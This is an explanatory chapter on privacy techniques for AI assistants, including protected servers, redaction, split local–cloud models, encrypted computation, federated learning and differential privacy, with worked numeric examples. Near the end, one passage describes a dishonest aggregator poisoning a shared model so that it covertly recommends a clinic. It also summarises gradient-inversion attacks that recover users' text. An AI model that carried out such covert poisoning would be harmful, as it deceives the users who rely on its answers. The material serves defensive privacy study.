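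Unusual habits make a user easier to identify. Someone who regularly uploads very large documents might stand out even with a relay hiding their address, because Google could match the time at which a phone obtained its credentials with a large request soon afterwards. Google says it is hard to match requests to users because so many people use the service at once. That defence is weaker when fewer people are using the service, such as when a feature is new or late at night.

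The server's protection ends when the reply reaches the phone. From then on, a remark about a possible pregnancy is as exposed as anything else stored there.

### AI in encrypted chats

These limits matter most for messaging apps, such as WhatsApp, that use end-to-end encryption so that even the company running the service cannot read messages. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain the concern in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the company cannot read messages, but no such guarantee covers what happens to a message after it reaches a phone. AI features make the boundary between what is and isn't guaranteed less clear. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about features that run entirely on the device, but they question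 whether TEEs solve the problem when the work moves to a company's server.

When a protected server processes messages, users have to rely on Meta's conduct and competence, which end-to-end encryption had made unnecessary. Meta doesn't have the key it would need to break that encryption from outside, but it could read a message in a protected server by tampering with a machine it owns or exploiting a bug in software it wrote. Both are hard, and doing either secretly and at scale would be harder.

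Meta can reply that people want summaries, and that many would otherwise paste their chats into an ordinary chatbot. For them, the protected server is a clear improvement. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta also commits to keeping these features optional, disclosing when they use the system, and letting people block them in their most sensitive chats.

When the woman asks for a summary of the chat, her sister's messages go to the server too, although her sister may have chosen an encrypted app because she distrusts Meta. The sister can protect herself only if she knows about the setting that blocks AI features and turns it on. Defaults therefore matter more than options, and EFF asks that AI built into a device get no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

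In November 2026, the encrypted messaging app Signal updated its iPhone and Android apps to keep AI agents out of private chats. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that the block is on by default. *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* (Cluley, 2026) reports that it targets assistants from Apple and Google that can read what is on the screen. A user who pastes a Signal message into an assistant still sends it wherever that assistant runs.

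## Hiding data without trusted hardware

Users of a protected server have to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the building. Three other methods need no special chip. The phone can strip identifying details from a prompt before sending it. It can keep the documents on the device and send narrower questions to a cloud model. It can also encrypt the data so that a server can compute on it without decrypting it. Redaction and task splitting still let the cloud company read some of the content, while encryption hides all of it but makes the model extremely slow.

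### Removing identifying details

A redaction program on the user's device looks for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details, replaces each with a placeholder such as PERSON_1, and keeps a list of what the placeholders stand for. The cloud company sees the rest of the prompt, and the cloud model writes its answer using the placeholders. The program then puts the real details back.

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many sensitive details remain in prompts after automatic redaction. The researchers generated 1,300 prompts from templates, containing 4,014 sensitive details, and ran them through a program that combines fixed patterns with a tool for recognising names. In the prompts about people, 7.0% of the details came through word for word, or 15.3% counting fragments. The program caught every email address and phone number, since these have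 a predictable form, but let through 12.3% of personal names and 25.9% of organisations' names. It also let through 79.8% of employee numbers until the researchers specified their format, after which it caught them all.

The study's headline leak rate is much lower, at 0.6%. The researchers got it by adding a 3-billion-weight local model that answered easy prompts itself and reworded the others before sending them to the cloud. But the local model kept 472 of the 500 prompts about people, so only 28 reached the cloud. Rewording alone cut the leak only from 15.3% to 13.9% and added nearly two seconds to each request. The study didn't check how good the local answers were.

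Redaction also made answers worse. A 4-billion-weight model answered 100 prompts in both original and redacted form, then judged its own answers, and it preferred the answer to the original about 79% of the time. A different judge gave a similar result on 20 prompts. Agyemang and colleagues call this loss of quality modest, but the test didn't measure how much worse the answers were, and a large cloud model might handle placeholders better.

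A language model can also do the redacting. In *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights missed 12.9% of 3,250 planted secrets, one with 30 billion missed 54.4% of 215, and one with 70 billion missed 1.2% of 250. The samples are too uneven to show much about the effect of model size, but the best result came from a model that would take up 35 GB at 4 bits per weight, far more than a phone can hold in memory. The smallest model caught all the personal secrets, including medical data. That protects the user's privacy, but in a health question it also removes the information the user is asking about.

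The appointment example shows a harder problem. Suppose the woman's phone removes her name, her sister's name and the name of the town, and sends this:

*PERSON_1 has had a raised pulse for nine days, has told PERSON_2 that she can't face coffee, and has missed the reminder for her period. Find a doctor's appointment that avoids the staff meeting at the primary school where she is deputy head, and lifeboat training on Thursday.*

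A deputy head who crews a lifeboat is probably rare enough that her colleagues would recognise her at once. Deleting both details would help, but the model needs to know when she is free. It would be better for the phone to send only her free times, but then software on the phone has to recognise that her job title is a clue to her identity and the time of the meeting isn't.

Agyemang and colleagues tested 20 prompts that identified people only by description, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. A judge model rated 95% of them as still pointing to the same person after redaction, and 100% after rewording. The test is crude because the judge was told whom each prompt described, which makes recognition easier, and it also scored the untouched prompts at 95%. But other work suggests that strangers can also identify people from indirect clues. In *From Weak Cues to Real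 Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave AI agents film ratings without names, from a dataset that Netflix released for a competition. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, against 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents also traced some redacted chat logs to particular individuals by checking details against public sources. *RAT-Bench* (2026), which scores anonymisation tools by whether a model can still work out who someone is, found that even the best tools fall well short of preventing this when indirect clues remain.

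If the woman is logged in, her account also identifies her to the company, even with her name removed from the text. Redaction protects her sister better than it protects her, unless the request goes through an anonymous relay as well.

### Splitting the task

A private document can stay on the phone instead of being redacted and sent to the cloud. A small model on the phone reads the document, and a large cloud model decides what to ask about it.

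The best-known version is *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford. At first, the two models chatted freely, but only the local one could see the document. The small model performed poorly on long documents and multi-part instructions. In the improved version, the cloud model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and attaches one simple question to each. The local model answers each question or abstains, and the phone sends the useful answers back. The cloud model then replies to the user or starts another round.

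The researchers tested this on financial reports, patients' health records and scientific papers, with GPT-4o as the cloud model.

| Set-up | Accuracy, all three tests | Accuracy, health records | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 72.4% | 74.8% | $0.233 |
| Local model alone, 8 billion weights | 44.4% | 46.8% | none |
| Free chat, 8 billion weights | 63.0% | 63.5% | $0.008 |
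| Minions, 8 billion weights | 70.9% | 74.0% | $0.042 |
| Minions, 3 billion weights | 66.2% | 70.3% | $0.052 |

Narayan and colleagues report that Minions was 5.7 times cheaper than GPT-4o alone and kept 97.9% of its accuracy, while free chat was 30.4 times cheaper and kept 87%. The 87% overstates what free chat added, since the local model scored 44.4% alone. Free chat closed about two thirds of the gap between the local model and GPT-4o, and Minions closed about 95%. The cost figures leave out the user's own hardware and electricity. The last row matters most for phones, because the 3-billion-weight model scored only 21.3% alone.

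Minions was designed to save money, and Narayan and colleagues state that it doesn't address privacy. The cloud model receives the user's full question. The local model returns each answer with an explanation and a citation from the document, so the cloud model can check the reasoning. If the cloud model's query is whether any message mentions feeling sick, the phone may send back the sister's message itself.

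Accuracy also tends to rise with the amount the cloud reads. Splitting the document into 5-page pieces instead of 100-page ones raised accuracy by 11.7 points but sent 2.4 times as many tokens to the cloud model. Going from one question per round to 16 raised accuracy by up to 14 points and doubled the cloud's reading costs. A designer concerned with privacy would want larger pieces and fewer questions per round.

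*Ask Without Telling* (2026) points out that hiding the private values in a question still leaves the task visible. If a woman's device sends a cloud model the question "which early signs distinguish a viral infection from pregnancy?", the question alone reveals most of what she would want to keep private. In the paper's method, the local model disguises the task as a different one with the same structure, then applies the cloud model's solution to the original task on the device. But if the solution fails there, the follow-up request may reveal what the disguise had hidden.

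Some designs have the two models write the answer together, token by token, and these leak private data in less obvious ways. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) studied speculative decoding, the drafting method described earlier, with the small model on the user's device and the large one in the cloud. The small model had read the private documents, so its drafts contained private details. In a test with a planted secret code, the code never appeared in the answer but reached the cloud in drafts that the large model rejected.

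The paper's remedy lets each message to the cloud depend only on the public part of the question and the answer the user sees. On school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud, this raised the accuracy of a tiny local model, with half a billion weights, from 41% to 83%. Sending the whole problem to the cloud gave 92%. Having the cloud write a program for the device to run on the hidden numbers gave 69% and leaked nothing. The method that reached 83% sets no limit on how much the answer itself may reveal. In the appointment example, the answer is that she may be pregnant, so hiding everything else would protect very little.

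*Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) reports the same trade-off. On its MedPriv test set, a 3-billion-weight model that could read the private context scored 50.1%, and pairing it with a 70-billion-weight cloud model raised the score to 66.4%. The cloud sees each token that the two models agree on, and could recover some of the private evidence from those tokens.

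Routing has this problem most directly, because it sends the whole request, and hard requests often include the most background. In the redaction study, the local model kept 94% of the simple prompts about people, but only 54% of those that identified someone by description and 38% of those containing company code. It therefore sent out a larger share of the prompts that redaction was worst at cleaning.

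### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption scrambles numbers so that arithmetic on the scrambled values carries through to the hidden ones. Take a toy version. The woman's phone has two pulse readings, 72 and 75, and a secret key, 10,007. To encrypt a reading, it adds a random multiple of the key:

72 + 5 × 10,007 = 50,107

75 + 8 × 10,007 = 80,131

The server receives only 50,107 and 80,131. It adds them and returns 130,238. The phone divides this by the key and keeps the remainder, 147, which is 72 + 75. Multiplication also works. The server's product is 4,015,124,017, and dividing it by the same key leaves a remainder of 5,400, which is 72 × 75.

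This toy example is easy to break. Anyone who guesses that the first number hides a 72 can subtract 72 to get a multiple of the key. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to every encrypted number, but each multiplication leaves less room for the errors before they corrupt the data. Before the room runs out, the server has to restore it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. The server must also use sums and products to approximate every other kind of step in the model.

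A language model performs billions of multiplications per token, so running one on encrypted data takes an enormous amount of computation. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on encrypted prompts of 128 tokens. Processing the prompt took 22 to 41 seconds on eight GPUs, depending on the type of GPU, before the model produced any output. In *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) still judged such systems "far from practical deployment".

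On 30 November 2026 Belfort Labs released Bel-0, a public preview of a chatbot that runs entirely on encrypted data. Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the chatbot runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, starts answering within five seconds and produces about two tokens a second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed as 1.7 tokens a second, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute.

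Belfort doesn't say how much slower this is than ordinary inference, but memory bandwidth gives a rough estimate. At 16 bits per weight the model takes 16 GB, so one B200 could produce up to 500 tokens a second for a single user. Bel-0 produces 1.7 tokens a second on eight B200s, about 1/2,400 as many per chip. Batching would widen the gap, since Bel-0 serves one user at a time. Belfort estimates that sharing a chip among several users could bring the cost to 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million. GPT-4o, a far stronger model, cost $10 per million output tokens in January 2025.

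Belfort acknowledges other limits. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, which is enough for the line about nine days of raised pulse but not for two weeks of messages. The prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens, and each conversation is limited to one question and one answer. All users of the preview share one secret key, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted prompt can decrypt it, and Belfort tells people to enter only test data. De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key describes the intended design, not the preview. Testers have already used their own keys, but each key requires a one-time upload of about 45 GB of further keys that the server needs for its arithmetic.

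Two limits would remain in a finished product. The server would still see the timing, size and network address of each request, as with any cloud service. The operator could also run a different model from the one the user asked for, and the user would have no way to tell. With this kind of encryption, the operator still controls what processes the data, whereas a protected server with attestation at least provides evidence about its software.

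Smaller models are a better fit for now. Google has worked with Belfort on a program that detects a wake word in encrypted audio, and with other companies on a credit-card fraud detector.

Secure multiparty computation spreads the data over several servers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose the phone splits each reading into two random-looking shares, keeping only remainders after division by 1,000:

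| | Server A | Server B | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 613 | 459 | 1,072, leaving 72 |
| Second reading | 288 | 787 | 1,075, leaving 75 |
| Each server adds its own column | 901 | 246 | 1,147, leaving 147 |

Either server's numbers, taken alone, are random and reveal nothing. Additions need no communication between the servers. Multiplying two hidden numbers *a* and *b* does, because each server has only part of both. A standard trick uses random numbers *x* and *y* and their product *z*, which the servers also hold only as shares. They reveal to each other *d* = *a* − *x* and *e* = *b* − *y*, which look random, and then use the identity

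*ab* = *z* + *dy* + *ex* + *de*

Each server can work out its share of the right-hand side alone. But every multiplication uses up a fresh *x*, *y* and *z* and requires an exchange of messages, and a language model needs a vast number of multiplications. *SharedRequest* (2026) says these methods offer strong privacy but require too much computing and communication for practical use. Agyemang and colleagues put the overhead at 100 to 1,000 times. According to *SecMoE* (2026), most tests have used small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2. PUMA, one of the larger attempts and listed among earlier work in *FESC* (2026), took five minutes to run LLaMA-7B.

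The protection ends if the servers pool their shares, so the user has to trust that they won't and that no court will order both to hand them over. Some designs avoid this problem by making the user's device one of the two parties, but the device must then handle much of the computation and network traffic. Others combine the two kinds of encrypted computing, though *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion between them as adding substantial overhead.

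| Method | Whom or what the user trusts | Slowdown | Largest model shown | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The program that finds the details, and the cloud company with whatever it misses | About 0.02 seconds, or 2 seconds with rewording | Any cloud model | Context, missed names, the account |
| Task splitting | The local model's choice of what to send, and the cloud company with what it receives | Up to 5 times in favourable cases, by Narayan and colleagues' estimate | Any cloud model | The question, quoted evidence, often the answer |
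| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics and the user's own app | Thousands of times | 8 billion weights | Time, size and network address |
| Multiparty computation | Servers that don't collude | 100 to 1,000 times | 7 billion weights | Time, size and network address |

The slowdowns explain why companies have invested in protected hardware, which slows large models by a few per cent. Biderman and colleagues, of the Stanford group, recall that most of the feedback on Minions was about whether people could chat privately with a cloud model, and they responded with a protected server. Agyemang and colleagues recommend answering on the device where possible, redacting and rewording what has to leave it, and using a protected server when the context itself identifies someone. If none of these is safe enough, they advise refusing to send the request.

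## Federated learning improves a shared model without collecting raw data

The previous sections dealt with protecting data during inference, such as the woman's request for help with her week. Federated learning applies to training. To improve a keyboard's word predictions, a company could copy millions of people's messages to its servers and train a model on them. With federated learning, each phone instead trains its own copy of the model on the messages it holds and sends back only the changed weights, called an update. The company combines the updates into one improved model, which can run on the phone or in a data centre.

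### Averaging the weights

McMahan, Moore and colleagues, all at Google, named the method and gave it its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of devices and sends them the current weights.
2. Each device trains those weights on its own data, usually for many steps.
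3. Each device returns its new weights.
4. The server sets the new weights to the average of the returned ones, each multiplied by that device's share of the data.

Suppose the model has a single weight, currently 0.50, and three phones take part.

| Phone | Training examples | Share of the data | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
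| C | 60 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The last column adds up to 0.60, which becomes the weight for the next round. A plain average would have given 0.57, so the phone with the most examples moved the result towards its own value. The server repeats this calculation for each of the millions of weights in a real model.

Phones have slow connections, so they train for several steps before sending their results. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging works better when every phone starts a round from the same weights. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different starting points, the combined model performed badly.

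### What an update reveals

Each model update comes from private data and can reveal some of it. In a simple language model with one weight per word, training changes only the weights of words the user typed, so the update effectively lists those words.

Larger models leak text less directly. They represent each token as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Each training step computes a gradient, the change to make to the model. In the first attention layer, the gradient is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the user's text. The server knows the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, so it can test which ones fit the mixture. *DAGER* (2024) uses this test to find the tokens, then rebuilds the sentences by adding one token at a time and checking each attempt against the second layer's gradient. It recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost word for word.

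The attack has two main conditions. The server must have access to one device's own update, and the texts must contain fewer tokens in total than there are numbers in the embedding (4,096 for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2). That limit would allow a few dozen messages but not a year's worth.

The evidence is mixed on whether images can be recovered from model updates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from one update, without tampering with the model. If only one image activates a given artificial neuron, dividing one part of that neuron's gradient by another recovers the image exactly. The attack then subtracts that image's contribution from the update, which often isolates another image, and repeats. But it requires the gradient from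 a single training step and a model whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, and few modern image models have such a first layer.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the more common attack, which adjusts a guessed image until it produces the same update as the real one. They concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" with modern image models if the server follows the rules. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but their tests look careful. They didn't test attacks that solve for the data directly or servers that break the rules, and they warn that their result may not carry over to other kinds of data. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict *DAGER*, and text looks more exposed than images.

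### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the total of the updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) showed how phones can supply that total while hiding each contribution behind random numbers that cancel out when the contributions are added.

In the round above, each phone multiplies its weight by its number of examples, which gives 6, 12 and 42. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, through the same kind of key exchange that a phone uses with a protected server. One phone in the pair adds the mask to its result and the other subtracts it. Each phone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000.

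| Phone | True value | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +250 | +910 | | 166 |
| B | 12 | −250 | | +480 | 242 |
| C | 42 | | −910 | −480 | 652 |

The numbers the phones send look random, but they add up to 1,060, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 60. The phones can hide their example counts the same way, so the server learns only that these total 100. Dividing 60 by 100 gives 0.60, as before.

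If phone C loses its connection before sending its number, the masks it shares with the other two phones remain in their numbers and make the total wrong. Each phone therefore splits its mask secret into pieces beforehand and distributes them among the other phones, so that enough of the remaining phones can rebuild it. But C may only be slow, and if its number arrives after the server has rebuilt its secret, the server could unmask it. To prevent this, every phone adds a second, private mask. For each phone, the others help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

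With about 1,000 phones and a model of a million weights, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. The bigger difficulty is that every pair of phones must share a mask, and 6,500 phones form about 21 million pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each phone shares masks with only a few others.

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but the combined update can still reveal private information. If one user in the round typed a rare surname, the server may learn that somebody typed it.

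### Clipping, noise and epsilon

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person. It starts by clipping, which shrinks any update larger than a fixed limit. In the example, the three phones changed the weight by +0.10, −0.10 and +0.20. With a limit of 0.15, the last change becomes +0.15. Each phone then usually counts equally, however much data it holds, so the average change is +0.05.

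The server then adds random noise in proportion to the limit. Google's keyboard has used noise with a standard deviation of seven times the limit, which here is 1.05 on the total. Averaged over three phones, that is 0.35, seven times the change it is supposed to hide, and the round would not improve the model. Averaged over 6,500 phones, it is 0.00016. Differential privacy therefore harms the model much less when many phones take part. The real system also links the noise from one round to the next, which changes the figures but not this conclusion.

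The strength of the protection is usually given as epsilon (ε). For any result the training might produce:

probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data + δ

The same holds with the two cases swapped, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose someone studies the finished model to find out whether the woman's phone took part, starting from a 50% estimate that it did. With an ε of 1, the model can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With an ε of 9, it can raise it to at most 99.99%. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Google's Zheng Xu calls an ε of 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong. Taken literally, a guarantee with an ε of 9 is very weak, but it covers the worst attacker imaginable, and real attackers probably learn far less.

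Differential privacy is not designed to hide what is true of people in general, whatever the value of epsilon. If a model learns from other phones that losing the taste for coffee often accompanies pregnancy, it can apply that to a woman whose own phone never took part in training.

### Google's keyboard and other deployments

The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report on more than twenty models, each for one language or region and trained on at least 6,500 phones per round. They estimate that each model had between 0.8 million and 16.6 million phones available. For the seven models that re-rank candidate words, epsilon ranged from 5.13 to 9.56 with a δ of one in ten billion. The model for Portuguese in Portugal, which had the fewest phones, had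 the highest epsilon and so the weakest privacy guarantee.

The noise reduced quality only slightly. People picked the US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the previous model, which Google had trained without noise. Google now requires differential privacy for every new neural language model in Gboard.

Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, which was notably slower. For the others, Google's server could see each phone's clipped update before adding the noise. In that case, an epsilon of 9 measures how much the woman's typing could reveal to someone who studies the keyboard's model. Her protection from Google depended on Google discarding the updates.

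*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has also used federated learning for emoji suggestions and quick replies, and that Apple has used it for its keyboard and Siri's speech recognition. Hospitals and banks have trained shared models on medical records and payment fraud.

### Training inside attested servers

Masks are slow, and the alternative is to have a trusted execution environment (TEE) add up the phones' updates. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that this requires less of each phone, and Meta built such a system several years ago. In Meta's system, phones still train the model, and a protected server combines their updates. By 2025, Google was using TEEs to find new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages (InfoQ, 2025).

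In Google's newest system, which Daly and colleagues describe, phones no longer train the model. Each phone encrypts its raw training data and uploads it with a policy naming the exact programs that may process it. A key service, itself running in TEEs, releases the decryption key only to a server whose attestation matches the policy. Before uploading, the phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software are in a public log. Training, clipping and noise addition then happen inside the protected servers, and the keys expire after a set time.

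| Japanese model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time to gather contributions | 38 days, during training | about 6 days, before training |

Under the old system, 35.5 million phones were available, but most never received a task from the server, and another 6.5 million received one and failed to finish it. Uploading a file is much easier than finishing a task. Collecting all the data first also lets the program space out each phone's contributions, so it needs less noise to provide the same privacy.

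For an English model, Google cut its privacy budget from 0.641 to 0.215 and the training time from two months to three weeks. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast as before and corrected the keyboard about as often. The budget uses a different unit, ρ, which a standard formula converts:

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With the earlier δ, cutting the budget to a third lowers the upper bound on epsilon from 8.3 to 4.7, a reduction of slightly less than half.

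In 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, by Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, still described federated learning as a way of keeping typed text on the phone. The following year, Google proposed a new definition based on people's control over their data and over the programs that may use it, and this definition doesn't require the data to stay on the phone. Outsiders can now read the program that trains the model, whereas nobody could check what the old server did. But a breach could now expose what people typed if an intruder breaks the trusted execution environment (TEE), as the TEE.fail researchers did with cheap equipment, while an intruder on the old server would have found only clipped updates.

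### Why large language models don't fit

Gboard's federated models are tiny. The 2023 ones had at most about 6 million weights, and the new system has so far trained models with up to 10 million. Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Training usually stores four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that steady the updates. At two bytes each, a model with 7 billion weights needs 56 GB, close to the 58 GB minimum reported in *FedKRSO* (2026). Training must also store intermediate results for every token. *CooperLLM* (2026) measured a total of 106 GB for a text of about 1,000 tokens. Phones and similar devices typically have 4 to 12 GB, according to *Beyond End-to-End* (2026).

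The network is the other obstacle. Each device would send 14 GB per round, which would take nearly four hours at the 1 MB/s that McMahan and colleagues assumed in 2016. Modern connections are faster, but 6,500 phones would still send the server 91 TB per round.

Most researchers therefore adapt an already trained model, which is called fine-tuning, and change only a small part of it. They usually use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables of numbers whose product is added to those weights as a correction. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two tables with 16 columns each hold 128 times fewer numbers. This solves most of the network problem but only part of the memory problem, because the device must still hold the frozen weights and the intermediate results. The 7-billion-weight model needed 24.6 GB with LoRA. Among 200 simulated devices, a quarter had enough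 memory for 1,000 tokens and a tenth for 4,000, and all of those had at least 32 GB.

Work on actual phones is more modest. *Just Talk Once* (2026) fully fine-tunes only models with fewer than a billion weights and uses LoRA for larger ones. *Beyond End-to-End* saves memory by training one small add-on module at a time. According to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*, Google relies partly on artificial training examples, generated with privacy protections, for Gboard's proofreading, which runs on a large model.

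Sending fewer numbers doesn't make an update safe. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) reconstructed text from the updates of partly frozen models. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) assumed a dishonest server that sends out a model altered so that the user's tokens appear in the LoRA update. The user would probably not notice, because people rarely watch their phones train overnight.

### Who directs the training

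Google decides what Gboard's models learn to predict, which phones qualify, how much noise to add and which finished model to release. The phones supply data and sometimes computation. Their owners can opt out, and under the new system they or an auditor can read the training program but not change it. Google can still keep secret some steps that process each person's data separately. Clipping deliberately limits each user's influence, so one phone among 6,500 can move the average by only 1/6,500 of the clipping limit. This protects well against sabotage, but it also prevents any user from steering the model by taking part.

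Masks and noise don't limit what the server's owner can do to the shared model after averaging. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that reconstructs users' training text from their updates, inserts an advertisement for a clinic and trains the shared model further on the altered text. The model then recommends the clinic in answers that otherwise read normally. Secure aggregation would make users' text harder to reconstruct, but an owner could insert the advertisement into other text.

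Federated averaging doesn't require a single owner, though. The server does simple arithmetic, which a group of hospitals could run jointly, agreeing by contract on what the model predicts, who may join and who keeps a copy. They would also have to decide how much weight each hospital gets in the average. Weighting by data gives the hospital with the most data the most influence, as with phone C above, while equal weighting gives a small clinic as much influence as a university hospital.

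Secure aggregation protects participants less when there are few of them. If only two hospitals use it, each can subtract its own contribution from the total and see exactly what the other sent. Noise strong enough to hide a whole hospital's contribution would ruin the model, so they could only add enough to hide individual patients.

Two Swedish healthcare providers ran into this problem when they used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that the other could extract. The providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues, who recount the case, worry that excessive fear of such attacks ends useful work. They report that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning where a project assesses its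 risks.

The regulator had a point in this case. Models for tables of patient records often begin with the kind of fully connected layer that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi exploited, and their attack recovered a complete batch of 64 table rows. The attack needs the gradient from a single training step, so hospitals that train for many steps between exchanges would be safer, though how much safer is unclear. Joint control would also cover only the member hospitals, and patients would have a say in governing the model only if the contract gave them one.

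## Why companies run models centrally, and when they do not

Phones can now answer many of the questions people ask, but the best-known assistants still run mainly on their makers' servers. Cost explains much of this. A data-centre chip can serve many people at once, while a phone serves one and is idle most of the day.

### One pass over the weights

Like a phone, a data-centre chip has to read the model's weights again for every step of decode. If it serves 64 people together, though, one reading produces a token for each of them. It must also read each person's key-value cache, so every extra person adds a little work. For a batch of *B* people:

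time per step ≈ (bytes of weights + *B* × bytes of one person's cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

tokens per second ≈ *B* ÷ time per step

As long as the weights are much larger than the caches, doubling the batch nearly doubles the output at the same hourly cost for the chip. The gain stops when the arithmetic, which grows in proportion to the batch, takes longer than reading from memory.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how batching affects the output of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, the successor to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Reading the model's 500 GB of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each person's cache adds only 0.0005 milliseconds with a context of about 8,000 tokens. Output therefore keeps rising until about 870 people share the rack, and beyond that a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. With contexts of 25,000 tokens, typical of coding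 agents, the limit is 130 people. An assistant that reads two weeks of messages before it answers gains less from batching than one that answers a short question.

Measurements show the same pattern, but also slower responses for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two November results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. With 5 requests at a time the system produced 804 tokens a second, and with 1,536 it produced 48,929, about 61 times as many. But each user's speed fell from 161 tokens a second to 32. Under the heavier load, one request in ten waited more than 9.2 seconds for its first token, compared with 0.2 seconds under the lighter load. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes that larger batches also need more memory for the caches.

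Batching saves electricity too, by a factor of 11 to 20 in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' measurements.

### A rented chip and a laptop

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes that an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour. The chip reads about 3,350 GB a second. Suppose it runs a 15 GB model, such as Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits, and each person's cache takes 0.15 GB, enough for a context of about 4,000 tokens. The chip then reads 15.15 GB per step to produce one token for one person, and 24.6 GB per step to produce 64 tokens for 64 people.

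| People served at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens, always busy | Busy 80% of the time | Busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | $2.51 | $3.14 | $25.12 |
| 64 | 8,715 | $0.06 | $0.08 | $0.64 |

These costs are best-case estimates. When Epoch AI fitted its own formula to 111 real test runs, the chips achieved only about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, so true costs may be several times higher. Low use does raise the cost per token, though. According to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), an H100 running the older Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million tokens when it received one request a second. That was more than the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far better model.

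A chip needs many customers to stay full. In the example, each of the 64 people gets 136 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply takes 3.7 seconds and the chip can handle about 17 requests a second. That is the traffic of roughly 75,000 people who each ask 20 questions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. A family with its own server will never generate that much traffic, and a small company may struggle to. Large companies can, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their models.

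DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published usage and cost figures for one day of running its models, which The Decoder summarises. In 24 hours in February 2025, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens on an average of 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072, or about 11 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. A cache supplied 56.3% of the input, which reduced the cost considerably.

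DeepSeek used 278 servers at peak demand and 82% of that number on average. When demand fell at night, it moved servers to research and training, whereas a phone's owner has no similar use for an idle chip.

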